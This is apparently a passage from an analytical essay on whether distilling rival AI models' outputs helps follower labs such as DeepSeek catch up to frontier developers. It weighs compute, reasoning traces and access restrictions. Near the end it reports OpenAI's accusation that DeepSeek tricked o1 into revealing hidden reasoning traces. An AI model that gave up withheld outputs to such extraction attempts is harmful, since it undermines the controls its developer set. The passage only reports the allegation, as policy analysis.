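Training on another model's outputs doesn't reliably help either, and researchers have often found that a particular teacher's outputs made the student worse. Lambert sees access to a rival's model largely as a substitute for chips, since a company that can't get enough chips can pay someone else to generate data.

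Patel draws a different conclusion from the short lag. Followers can extract data from a public model, but not its training tricks, its settings or small changes to its architecture. If those were driving most of the progress, he argues, catching up would be harder than it is. He concludes that data is the main driver and is easy to copy.

A short lag fits Patel's account, but it also fits one in which ideas spread quickly in other ways. Followers can learn training tricks when researchers change jobs or developers publish papers. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho describes a small academic team that came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. The team knew little more than the outline of the system's design. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of o1.

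Good engineering can also save compute without a teacher model. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that DeepSeek-V3's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. He credits DeepSeek's architecture and its use of less precise arithmetic. Just Security counters that the 2026 allegations make clear that Chinese efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". If true, the allegations show that DeepSeek wanted American models' outputs, but not how much of the elevenfold difference in chip-hours those outputs explain.

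Lambert's argument also has a gap. In reinforcement learning, the student has to produce its own attempts, but another model can write the problems and grade the attempts. Anthropic says companies also use Claude to write tens of thousands of problems for reinforcement learning, and that DeepSeek used it as a grader. According to Millidge, too little variety in the training problems and errors in the checker hold reinforcement learning back more often than a lack of starting examples does. He thinks developers have to overcome these obstacles themselves. But if a rival's model can do some of that work, access to it is worth more than you would estimate by counting copied answers.

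Ho's view falls between Lambert's and Patel's. He weakly guesses that distillation helps companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute narrow the gap severalfold, but not close it. He cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only part of its recipe, so he treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. He also cites GPT-5 mini, which probably has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5. Human voters preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini does much worse on some benchmarks.

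Distillation also works less well for smaller students. On AIME 2024, R1 scores 79.8% and its 32-billion-parameter student comes close, but its 1.5-billion-parameter student scores only 28.9%.

Distillation's effect on competition depends on whether it helps followers more than leaders. If it lets a follower use a third of the compute for the same result, a tenfold gap in compute effectively shrinks to 3.3-fold. But leaders distil too, with earlier access to the best teacher models and to their full output probabilities, which cancels some of the follower's gain. Followers also do a lot of their own research. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would be surprising if they were mainly copying.

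Catching up can still help a follower take the lead later, since it can then add its own inventions to a model already near the frontier. But Ho sees no reason to expect followers to find those inventions faster. Consistent with this, Josephson and his colleagues found that the algorithms with the largest gains, such as the transformer, took a lot of compute to develop and test.

### If followers lost access

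Anthropic says Chinese developers' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models", which implies that blocking access would slow them down. Patel's argument implies the same, though he doesn't make a prediction.

Millidge expects little lasting harm. China has plenty of experts who could write training examples, and he suspects that Chinese developers use models instead because it is cheaper and easier. He says Zyphra does the same. Without a teacher model, Chinese developers could also start reinforcement learning from their own models' filtered answers.

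In his Interconnected essay *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?* (2026), Kevin Xu predicts a temporary setback for some of China's leading AI companies. He visited most of these companies, including the three that Anthropic accused. He expects independent developers to suffer most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have valuable data of their own.

Others doubt that a block would work. Lambert thinks limits on chip sales would have far more effect. The analyst Ben Thompson calls stopping distillation "nearly impossible" in a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert also says that the best open-weight models are now strong enough that followers no longer need Claude or GPT as teachers. A follower that learned only from open-weight models might fall further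 behind the frontier, but it wouldn't have to start again.

Hidden reasoning traces offer a partial test of whether competitors need them to catch up. OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning, yet DeepSeek came close to o1 within months. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of tricking o1 into revealing the traces. Either the restriction failed or DeepSeek didn't need the traces, and R1-Zero is evidence that it could have managed without them. Google later hid Gemini's traces as well.

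Developers apparently still value reasoning traces. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

Anthropic tightened its checks on new accounts and its detection of distillation around the time of its February post. The average lag Epoch AI measured was a month longer in early 2026 than before, but this is weak evidence of the new measures' effect, because the period began before the post and a model released in April may have been trained on data collected in January. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April, scores about three points higher on the ECI than K2.5. GLM-5.2's lag of 3.4 months in June doesn't suggest a sudden slowdown either.

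Models that developers offer only to selected customers could provide a better test. If followers take much longer to match these models than generally available ones, access to outputs is probably an important part of catching up. The comparison would have to account for compute, since a restricted model may also be unusually large. Xu expects restrictions on models such as Anthropic's Mythos to make little difference.
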